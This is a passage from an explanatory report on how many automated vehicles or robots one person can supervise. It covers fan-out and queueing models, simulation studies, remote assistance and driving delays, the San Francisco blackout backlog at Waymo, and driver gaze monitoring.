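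A supervisor who stops partway through helping one vehicle to deal with another runs the same risk when she comes back. She may, for example, wrongly believe she has already told the first vehicle to move off. She can avoid this by finishing with each vehicle before turning to the next, but then the others wait longer. A routine problem probably doesn't justify the interruption, though an urgent one may.

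Neither experiment required people to understand a new street. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites more relevant research, in which Wang and colleagues examined how switching between tasks increases operators' errors and delays. The nearest measurement in seconds comes from Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), in which a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. These drivers had been reading rather than watching another vehicle, so the figure only suggests how much switching between vehicles might delay a supervisor. A supervisor who was already watching traffic might need less time, or more if she confuses the two streets.

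Switching between robots is harder in mixed fleets. According to Olsen and Goodrich, a person who turns to a different kind of robot has to recall what that robot can do as well as where it is. Some simulations deliberately include this difficulty. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one in which a single operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

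A better display can make each scene easier to learn. A robot's forward camera shows only what is in front of it, so the supervisor has to remember or look up what is beside and behind it. Olsen and Goodrich recommend keeping that information on the screen. They also warn that when software picks the next robot, the supervisor may take longer to understand the situation because she doesn't know why the software picked that robot.

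### How many machines: the fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction it is given until it meets an obstacle. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its goal. Averaged over many trips, effectiveness falls with time since the last instruction, because the robot has met an obstacle on more of the trips. Neglect time ends when the average drops below a threshold that the researcher chooses.

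If a robot needs interaction time *IT* and then runs for neglect time *NT*, it takes up a fixed share of the person's time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

```
share of attention = IT / (IT + NT)

fan-out = 1 / share of attention
        = (IT + NT) / IT
        = NT / IT + 1
```

With 60 seconds of neglect and 15 seconds of interaction, each robot takes 15/75, or a fifth, of the supervisor's time, so she can handle five. After helping the first robot for 15 seconds, she has 60 seconds, just enough to help four others, before the first needs her again. The ratio *NT*/*IT* is the number of robots she can help while the first one runs alone, and the "+1" is the first one.

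She has no time to spare in this schedule. If one robot takes 20 seconds instead of 15, every later robot gets help late.

Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises fan-out to nine, and so does halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds. But improving one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time. If the instructions take long enough to write, a person can handle fewer of these robots than of simpler ones. Neglect time also rises if the robot just drives more slowly, but then the robot takes longer to arrive.

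#### Testing the formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random and timing how long it made progress. Robots consistently made progress for longer than people actually left them alone. People redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and they set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to get round obstacles.

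The researchers therefore switched to activity time, *AT*, which runs from one instruction until the robot stops making progress or gets another instruction. They defined fan-out as *AT*/*IT*. Whether this agrees with the earlier formula depends on what the robot does while a person is instructing it. If it keeps working, *AT* equals *NT* + *IT*, and both formulas give five in the example. If it stands still, *AT* equals *NT*, and the new formula gives four. The supervisor still looks after five robots, but on average only four are working.

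In the main tests, groups of eight people raced each other for prize money. Each had 18 robots and ten targets to find. The robots came in three types, all controlled through the same interface. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots that were moving:

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
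| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

With the same interface, people kept about six times as many robots moving in the easiest condition as in the hardest. In another test with the simplest robots at their highest speed, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

Motivation also affected fan-out. In earlier sessions without prizes, some students took their payment without seriously trying, and fan-out was often low even though video suggested they could have done better. A supervisor's measured capacity therefore depends partly on how hard they are willing to work, and few people would sustain the effort of a competition for a whole shift.

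Each added robot may also increase the work of supervising the others. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots down, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, and the effort per interaction rose by almost 40 per cent. They attribute the extra effort to more monitoring and switching, but the evidence is indirect because they calculated effort from fan-out and activity time instead of measuring it. In the race with fewer obstacles, people had the highest fan-out and the lowest effort with the robots that planned their own routes, presumably because these robots did more of the problem solving.

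### Adding the time that machines wait

The basic formula describes an ideal supervisor who notices every problem immediately and never has two at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time, *WT*, to make it more realistic:

```
fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT = waiting in the queue
     + waiting because the supervisor has not noticed the problem
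```

Thinking through a problem and sending the solution still count as interaction. If the machines in the earlier example wait 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls from five to three (60/(15 + 15) + 1).

The formula counts a second of waiting the same as a second of interaction. This is reasonable when the supervisor has overlooked a problem, since she isn't helping any machine in the meantime. It is less convincing for queues, because while one drone waits she is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction. It may therefore overstate how much queues reduce the number of machines she has time for. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as a rough upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control.

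#### Four drones and twelve people

They tested the model on 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and participants had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. With the fourth, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

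| Source of delay | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on and sending a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Waiting in the queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Problem not noticed | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

These are probably totals for a session, not delays for single problems, because Cummings and Mitchell describe waiting time as accumulating. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. For example, people forgot to attack a target and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area.

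Including the waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 per cent in the busy session, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for people whose drones fired automatically. They had much less to do but still overlooked problems.

People did worst with the display that made suggestions. They kept trying to smooth out future busy periods and neglected what was happening at the time. Queues then built up late in the session, when several drones needed difficult changes. Useful advice from software can still harm a supervisor's awareness if following it takes up her attention.

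Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The researchers also assumed that anyone doing nothing while a drone had a problem had failed to notice it, and they counted that time as lost awareness. But the person could have been silently working out which drone to help first, so the 263.7 seconds may include some time spent thinking.

The experiment could not isolate the time people took to switch between drones. The software recorded which drone a person was working on, but not when she understood its situation. Cummings and Mitchell call reaching that understanding "cognitive reorientation". They count it as part of interaction time and say that nobody knows how much of that time it takes up.

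### How a queue grows

Averages such as *NT* and *IT* don't show that requests come at irregular times. Suppose that, on average, ten vehicles each request help once every 10 minutes and each request takes 20 seconds. The supervisor then gets about one request a minute and is busy a third of the time. If the requests were evenly spaced and all took exactly 20 seconds, no vehicle would have to wait.

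Real requests sometimes come close together. The standard simple model assumes that they arrive at random and independently, and that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Under this distribution, a request already in progress still needs 20 seconds on average, however long the supervisor has been working on it. The mean wait is therefore the average number of requests ahead of a new one, multiplied by 20 seconds:

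```
share of time busy         ρ = 20 s / 60 s = 1/3
average requests ahead     ρ / (1 − ρ)     = 0.5
mean wait                  0.5 × 20 s      = 10 s
```

The average vehicle waits 10 seconds and then takes another 20 to help. Two-thirds of vehicles don't wait at all, and the remaining third wait for 30 seconds on average. The wait grows slowly at first as requests become more frequent, and then very fast:

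| Each vehicle requests help every | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Vehicles that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33% | 10 s | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 67% | 40 s | 25% |
| 4 minutes | 83% | 100 s | 51% |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 100% | no limit | eventually all |

Tripling the original rate takes up all of the supervisor's time, leaving her none to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue tends to grow without limit.

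That result assumes that new requests keep coming however many vehicles are stuck. In a fleet of exactly ten, a stuck vehicle can't send a second request, so the supervisor gets fewer new requests as more vehicles stop, and this limits the queue. If each vehicle runs for 3 minutes 20 seconds on average after getting help, the mean wait settles at about 35 seconds.

The supervisor is likely to perform worse long before she reaches full capacity. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, she passes that point when each vehicle requests help slightly more than once every five minutes. If she then works more slowly, she becomes busier, and the queue grows faster than the table shows.

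Small delays in switching between vehicles also add up, because each vehicle waits while the supervisor switches to the ones ahead of it. If each switch adds five seconds, a request takes 25 seconds instead of 20. At the original request rate, the mean wait then rises from 10 seconds to about 18. Including its own five-second switch, the average vehicle is delayed by almost 13 seconds.

#### Several requests at once

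The model underestimates waits when a single cause, such as a power cut, stops many vehicles together, even if the long-run rate of requests is just as low. If all ten vehicles request help at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes while the supervisor helps the other nine, and the average wait is 90 seconds.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested, on a small scale, how well one person can help several automated vehicles at once. The researchers gave 23 people between one and four simultaneous requests from simulated vehicles approaching roadworks, and 120 seconds to deal with all of them. The vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but the person had to supply a route. People could handle several requests at once, but their performance got worse. The software allowed up to seven simultaneous requests, but four were already highly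 demanding in pilot tests.

People gave instructions by dragging out a path with the mouse, placing a series of points, or choosing between paths that the system offered. At the standard zoom level, they needed at least ten inputs per vehicle to drag a path, seven to place points and three to choose. They resolved the fewest requests when dragging, and they preferred choosing. A control room could therefore assign more vehicles to each person just by changing how people give instructions.

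### Watching without intervening

When people in an experiment both watch machines and help them, the results can't show which task limits a supervisor. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, Coventry University, 2025) tested only the watching. In the study, 24 people watched simulated automated vehicles on suburban streets and decided which needed help. A different operator would then, in theory, take over the vehicle.

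In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each person watched groups of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each, as videos on one large screen. The vehicles often stopped, for about 20 seconds on average, and most stops were harmless. About once every 10 minutes, each vehicle had a longer stop that might need help, such as staying still after a traffic light turned green or stopping with no explanation. The screen showed the view ahead, a timer, a short message explaining the stop and a coloured border that indicated risk.

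Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) found that people had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, misjudging situations and calling for help that the vehicles didn't need. The paper suggests that the task was too easy and made people over-alert. Underload usually makes people stop paying attention instead, but 15 minutes is a short time to become bored.

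The results for nine vehicles are less clear. According to the research abstract, people could temporarily manage surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance, but according to the university's announcement, performance dropped considerably at nine. Perhaps the drop was not statistically significant with 24 participants. Either way, a 15-minute trial is weak evidence that someone could watch nine vehicles for a whole shift.

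The announcement also gives an average response time of 13 seconds, which it compares with the time people need to evaluate a situation fully. That is much longer than most takeover times, but these supervisors had good reason to wait, since most stopped vehicles soon moved off by themselves. The 13 seconds cover only the decision to call an operator, who still has to learn the scene and act. Dividing the work between two people therefore adds a handover to the response.

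These figures show how the basic fan-out formula can overestimate the number of vehicles one person can supervise. With nine vehicles, the longer stops came about nine times in 10 minutes. At 13 seconds each, they would have occupied a supervisor for about two minutes, or a fifth of the time. If we treat 10 minutes as neglect time and 13 seconds as interaction time, the formula gives 600/13 + 1, or about 47 vehicles. Nobody in the experiment watched more than nine, and monitoring was best at five to seven. Checking harmless stops and scanning the other screens must also take up attention, which the formula leaves out. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) similarly criticize the usual model for assuming that a person switches between robots in an ideal sequence and for ignoring false alarms.

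#### An alert that made people intervene less

The coloured border normally turned amber when a vehicle had been still for 10 seconds. Bogg and Birrell expected this to help people spot vehicles that needed attention. To test this, they left the alert out of one long stop in each trial. Half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless.

The researchers expected people to miss more problems without the alert. Instead, people intervened more often without it, both when the stop was harmless and when it called for action. The alert therefore reduced needless interventions, but also some that the researchers wanted.

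Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a situation stays unresolved, and that the alert relieved this pressure by showing that the vehicle had registered the delay. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions were for vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops were long, and the supervisors could not see whether the passengers were making progress.

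A simpler explanation is that participants called for help because a vehicle's colour didn't match what they could see it doing. The experimenters had told them that amber meant a stop was probably temporary and that green meant the vehicle was not stopped. If a vehicle stood still without turning amber, participants could reasonably have concluded that it was faulty.

The text messages had the strongest influence. When the vehicle requested help, people intervened 92 per cent of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Following the messages this closely is efficient if the software is right about when it needs help, but the supervisor adds little protection if it is wrong.

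### Why estimates run from two to twelve

Bogg and Birrell report that published estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. Cummings and Mitchell found a similar range in earlier simulations, with one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles per person.

One of the lowest estimates comes from off-road driving. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used data on how long operators took to become aware of the situation and then to intervene. She concluded that one person could feasibly control two robots in both arid and wooded terrain. She also thought that an operator could control one robot while doing another task, but that it would then be difficult to keep the operator aware of the robot. In a related field study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scholtz,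 Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, compared the number and type of interventions in the two terrains and the time operators needed to gain awareness.

The studies gave people very different jobs:

| Study | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scholtz | Intervened in off-road driving | Two robots feasible |
| Colley and colleagues | Gave routes to vehicles that all requested help together | Up to four requests, with worse performance |
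| Olsen and Wood | Directed robots through a maze | 0.9 to 9.1 robots kept moving |
| Bogg and Birrell | Watched vehicles and called someone else | Best monitoring at five to seven |

A person who only watches machines can supervise more of them than one who also has to guide them, so part of the range comes from differences in the task rather than in the supervisors. Bogg and Birrell attribute much of the inconsistency to studies that mixed watching and guiding, because their results then depended on how long and how complicated the interventions were.

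Even for a fixed job, the number of machines one person can supervise depends on the machines and their surroundings. Olsen and Wood's participants handled almost twice as many route-planning robots when there were fewer obstacles. The same supervisor might manage six vehicles on quiet suburban streets but two in a city centre, or half as many once it starts to snow.

Researchers also set different standards for acceptable performance. If a stopped robot loses only a little time, a supervisor can let several wait and still keep the average wait acceptable. A supervisor should have fewer vehicles if a stopped one could block an ambulance, because the longest wait then matters more than the average. Fan-out also depends on the standard chosen, since neglect time lasts until performance falls below a threshold that someone has to pick.

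A supervisor can solve only one complex problem at a time and needs time to understand a new scene, so the attention available for supervising machines is limited. How many machines one person can supervise with that attention depends on the machines, the task, the display and the acceptable delay. An estimate of five or 12 machines is therefore meaningful only if it specifies these conditions.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commercial models propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles, which is well beyond the published range. If each request takes 20 seconds, an operator with 30 vehicles stays below 70 per cent busy only if each vehicle requests help no more than about once every 14 minutes. That is plausible for good software on familiar roads, but the calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that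 the operator doesn't have to watch vehicles that haven't requested help. If she also has to catch the problems that the software misses, the Coventry results suggest that 30 vehicles is far too many.

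## Taking over from a distance

When a driverless car gets stuck, the person who helps it may be hundreds of miles away, looking at a screen. Her task depends on whether she or the software controls the car's motion.

| Type of remote work | Who controls the motion | How soon the person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The vehicle | As soon as she sees a problem, even if the vehicle has not asked for help |
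| Remote assistance | The vehicle | Usually seconds to minutes after a request, while the vehicle waits or carries on |
| Remote driving | The person | Continuously, and within about a second in an emergency |

A remote driver is in the loop if she follows the scene while she steers, and a remote monitor is on the loop if she follows what the vehicle is doing. A remote assistant who waits for requests is out of the loop for every vehicle until one sends a request. She then has to understand a street she hasn't been watching, but she doesn't have to steer through it.

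In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff may only give information or advice, in line with a 2023 industry guideline. The guideline leaves steering, braking and accelerating to the vehicle.

In an example from Motional's reply, a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if the path is clear. A slow answer from the agent mostly delays the car, whereas a remote driver who responds slowly may hit something.

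### What a remote operator cannot see or feel

A driver in the car feels it brake and lean, and hears sirens, horns and tyres. She judges distance with two eyes and small head movements, and she can turn to look in any direction. A remote operator may have only flat camera images with a limited field of view, and may have to work out from them that the car is braking harder than she intended. A wide-angle image squeezed onto a small screen can also make other cars look further away than they are.

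In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) considers it inevitable that remote operators lose some awareness compared with someone sitting in the vehicle. She tested whether extra information would reduce this loss. People watched videos from a forward-facing camera, with or without a rear view and with or without sound, and answered questions about 16 driving scenes. She also measured their confidence, their workload and how present they felt in the scene. She highlights that people had worse situation awareness with the rear view.

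This casts some doubt on Olsen and Goodrich's advice to keep what is beside and behind a robot on the screen. A second picture gives the operator more to look at in the same time, so she may learn less about what is ahead. But she still needs the rear view before a lane change, so it may be better to show it when she needs it than to remove it. The people in the experiment were only watching, and a remote driver who has to change lanes might use the mirror differently.

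In another experiment, Mutzenich showed participants 360-degree driving videos on either a headset or an ordinary screen. Participants made decisions about the scenes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They decided faster and more accurately with the headset. A headset lets people look sideways by turning their heads, as they would in a car. But it also hides the rest of the control room, which could be a problem for someone who has to move between several vehicles.

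### What the link adds

The camera image takes time to reach the operator, and her command takes time to travel back. Motional gave Markey's staff separate figures for these delays, about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle and 80 milliseconds back to it. The difference is plausible because video contains much more data than a command.

Motional's agents do not drive, but its figures can illustrate how such a link would affect a remote driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the remote driver brakes 1.25 seconds after seeing the pedestrian, which is Green's estimate for an unexpected but common signal.

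```
pedestrian steps out                            0.00 s
image reaches the remote driver    (+0.30 s)    0.30 s
she presses the brake              (+1.25 s)    1.55 s
command reaches the car            (+0.08 s)    1.63 s
```

At 30 mph, the car travels about 22 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 17 metres if the remote driver were sitting in it. The extra 5 metres are due entirely to the delay in the communication link.

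Delay also makes steering harder, because the operator keeps correcting errors that no longer exist. Suppose a car is half a metre too far left, and its remote driver moves it back at a speed proportional to the error she sees, so that an error of half a metre makes her move it at half a metre per second. If the total delay, including her own response time, is one second, the car reaches the right position one second after it starts to move. But she is still responding to the half-metre error, so she keeps moving the car right. A second later, it is 25 centimetres too far right.

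Halving the delay in this example cuts the overshoot to about 2 centimetres. In general, if *k* is the strength of her corrections (here 1 per second) and *τ* is the total delay:

```
sideways speed = −k × (error τ seconds ago)

no overshoot                 kτ ≤ 1/e  ≈ 0.37
swings that die away         kτ between 0.37 and 1.57
swings that keep growing     kτ > π/2  ≈ 1.57
```

A remote driver can tolerate twice the delay by correcting half as strongly, but the car then takes longer to return to position. This is acceptable at low speed because the car covers less road in the meantime. Real drivers can do better than the model by learning to stop steering before the video shows the car in position.

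That works only if the delay stays about the same. May Mobility told Markey's staff that its one-way delay is normally 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. At 10 mph, a car travels about half a metre in 120 milliseconds and 2.2 metres in 500. A remote driver who had learned to allow for the picture being half a metre behind would misjudge the car's position by about 1.7 metres when the delay reached 500 milliseconds.

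Lost video frames cause a similar problem. At 30 frames a second, ten missing frames hide a third of a second, during which a car approaching at 30 mph covers about 4.5 metres. Frames that arrive unevenly can also make a steadily moving car seem to pause and then lurch forward. Lu and colleagues' participants found relative speed hard to judge even in uninterrupted animations.

#### How much delay is too much?

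The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects the delays that companies reported:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
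| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The senator's staff cite a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They add that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The 300-millisecond figure is therefore most relevant to Tesla, which allows some remote driving and did not disclose its delay. Even for remote driving, one limit can't suit every speed, because a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph.

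An operator's inattention can delay a response much more than the network does. In Newcastle University's experiment, reading added 5.3 seconds to remote drivers' reaction times, about 14 times Motional's round-trip delay.

### Remote staff in commercial service

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police.

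Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that agents do not continuously watch any vehicle. When a car sends a question, software passes it to a free agent with the right training. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then returns to a shared pool. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself and usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

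Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specialist can move it forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

Tesla's operators have more control. According to Tesla's letter, they answer requests from the car or a passenger, and can change the car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is going no faster than 2 mph, and they must begin from a standstill. Once the car's software grants them direct access, they can drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this gets a badly placed car out of the way sooner than sending someone to move it.

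Starting from a standstill is a sensible safeguard. It gives the operator time to look around first, so she doesn't have to regain awareness while controlling a moving car. Delay is still a problem once the car is moving, because at 10 mph it covers about 4.5 metres every second. The operator also still can't feel whether a wheel has touched the kerb.

Remote driving is apparently more common in China. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, Baidu and WeRide use operators who can drive their vehicles remotely, though details are scarce.

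Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The vigilance decrement should matter less for someone who answers calls than for someone watching for rare faults. But none of the companies told Markey how response times change over a shift.

### Why vehicles per agent is not a measure of capacity

Waymo's figures work out at about 43 vehicles per agent, far above the published estimates of two to 12. Waymo's agents don't supervise the vehicles between requests, so this ratio doesn't show that one person can supervise 43 vehicles. Whether 43 is too many depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes to handle.

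Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour on average. If we assume agents should be busy at most 70 per cent of the time, 70 of them can provide 176,400 seconds of help an hour.

| Agent time per request | Requests 70 agents can handle per hour | Equivalent rate for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8,820 | One every 2.7 miles |
| 5 minutes | 588 | One every 40 miles |

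Both rows have 43 vehicles per agent, but the capacity differs by a factor of 15. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every agent can answer every kind of request and that calls are spread evenly over the week.

The ratio of cars to agents is probably changing too. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars with 70 agents on duty, there will be 286 cars per agent. However, the latest public agent count appears to be from early 2026, and Waymo has told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves. If that continues, the number of agents could grow more slowly than the fleet without making anyone wait longer.

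None of this shows how many cars could get help at the same moment. If 70 agents each help one car, at most 70 cars can have an agent's full attention, however rarely cars normally call.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But as a precaution in its early days of operation, Waymo had also programmed them to ask a remote agent for confirmation in some cases.

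Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion.

Waymo later told California regulators that there were 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stuck for two minutes or longer, which seems to confuse stoppages with cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its robotaxis entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

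The number of stoppages alone does not explain the backlog. The 1,593 stoppages averaged about 2.4 a minute over those 11 hours. They would have kept less than one agent busy at 20 seconds each, and about 12 at five minutes each. If Waymo had roughly as many agents on duty as it did in February, the requests must have been much more concentrated in time, much more numerous than the stoppages, or much slower to resolve than five minutes. A shortage of agents with the right training could also have contributed. Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that the requests built up towards the evening, which supports the first explanation. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much each factor mattered without the request log.

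City staff also had to wait when they phoned Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person by SFCTA's count, or 62 by Waymo's.

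At a state hearing in January, Waymo's representative described the obstruction of emergency vehicles as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with the SFCTA's count of at least three vehicles, but even a small number of delays can be serious when one lasts 40 minutes.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the software's rule about asking for confirmation created the work and management decided how many people would be available to do it.

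Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed another problem in images from that night, which showed some robotaxis blocking others. An agent who handles each request separately may tell a car to go when the car in front can't move. To clear the junction, someone has to see all the cars together and free them in the right order. A supervisor therefore needs to know how the vehicles affect one another as well as what is around each one.

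Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less help. It also told supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when they are under pressure. This limits new demand but can't help cars that are already stuck.

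### What the companies have not disclosed

Markey's staff found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that its software has become better at handling such obstacles, but because the figures are shares, they don't show how often its cars now request help.

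The companies argue that these numbers are trade secrets and could mislead. Waymo points out that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, so a raw count would exaggerate how much they depend on people. May Mobility objects that companies don't measure requests in the same way. These are good reasons to agree on definitions and report answered and unanswered requests separately, but less convincing reasons to publish nothing, especially after a backlog blocked public roads.

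At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey, who accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", has asked federal safety officials to investigate its practices.

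Senator Edward J. Markey's other main criticism concerns Waymo's overseas agents. His office argues that distance increases the risk of delay, and that agents without a US driving licence may not know US road rules. Waymo replies that network routes matter more than physical distance, and that its overseas agents hold local licences and are trained in the relevant rules.

The argument about delay is fairly weak for remote assistance. Waymo's overseas link is 100 milliseconds slower each way than its domestic one, a small difference when agents take seconds to answer. Whether agents know the local rules is a more serious concern, because an agent who sees a clear picture can still misunderstand it.

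Markey's staff cite an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. They do not establish where the agent was or whether a slow connection contributed. But the case weakens the companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject unsafe advice. Software that checks whether a path is clear may find no obstacle beside a stopped school bus, so the agent has to recognise that the car must stop.

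A 2024 California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That would address waits like the 53-minute one in San Francisco, but the law does not limit how long the operator may then take to understand the scene and get the car moving.

### Forklifts, delivery robots and humanoids

Remote operation can also give operators a better view than they would have on the machine. Mutzenich's forklift study compared flat and curved monitors, and its qualitative findings suggest that operators could benefit from being able to vary their video feeds. For instance, a camera near the forks could show what a load hides from someone in the seat. These findings do not include takeover times.

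No intervention times appear to have been published for delivery, warehouse or humanoid robots in commercial service. The nearest evidence for remotely supervised ground robots comes from research such as the NIST off-road trials. Coventry's 13-second average for calling for help with simulated cars is another possible comparison, but those participants were already watching.

Even good figures for cars would apply poorly to some of these machines. A delivery robot moving at walking pace travels about half a metre during a round-trip delay of 0.38 seconds, and it can often wait on the pavement without much harm. A humanoid robot that freezes mid-step may fall, perhaps onto someone. Its own software has to keep it balanced, because it would hit the floor before a remote operator understood what was wrong.

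## What gaze and eye-closure monitoring can and cannot show

Many cars with partial automation have a camera pointed at the driver's face, and sound an alert if she looks away for too long or seems to be falling asleep. The camera measures what her eyes are doing. The manufacturer has to infer from this whether she is ready to take over, because nobody can pause traffic on a real road to ask her what she knows.

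### From camera image to alert

A typical driver monitoring system works in six steps:

1. Camera image: a camera near the steering wheel or instrument panel films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so that it also works at night.
2. Head and eye position: software finds the face, estimates which way the head is turned, and locates the pupils and eyelids.
3. Gaze direction: the software combines the angle of the head with the position of the pupils to calculate a line from the eyes.
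4. Region looked at: it compares that line with a map of the cabin to find whether the driver is facing the windscreen, a mirror, the central screen or her lap.
5. Dwell time: a timer measures how long her gaze stays in that region.
6. Alert: if she looks away from the road for longer than the limit, the car shows a message, makes a sound or vibrates.

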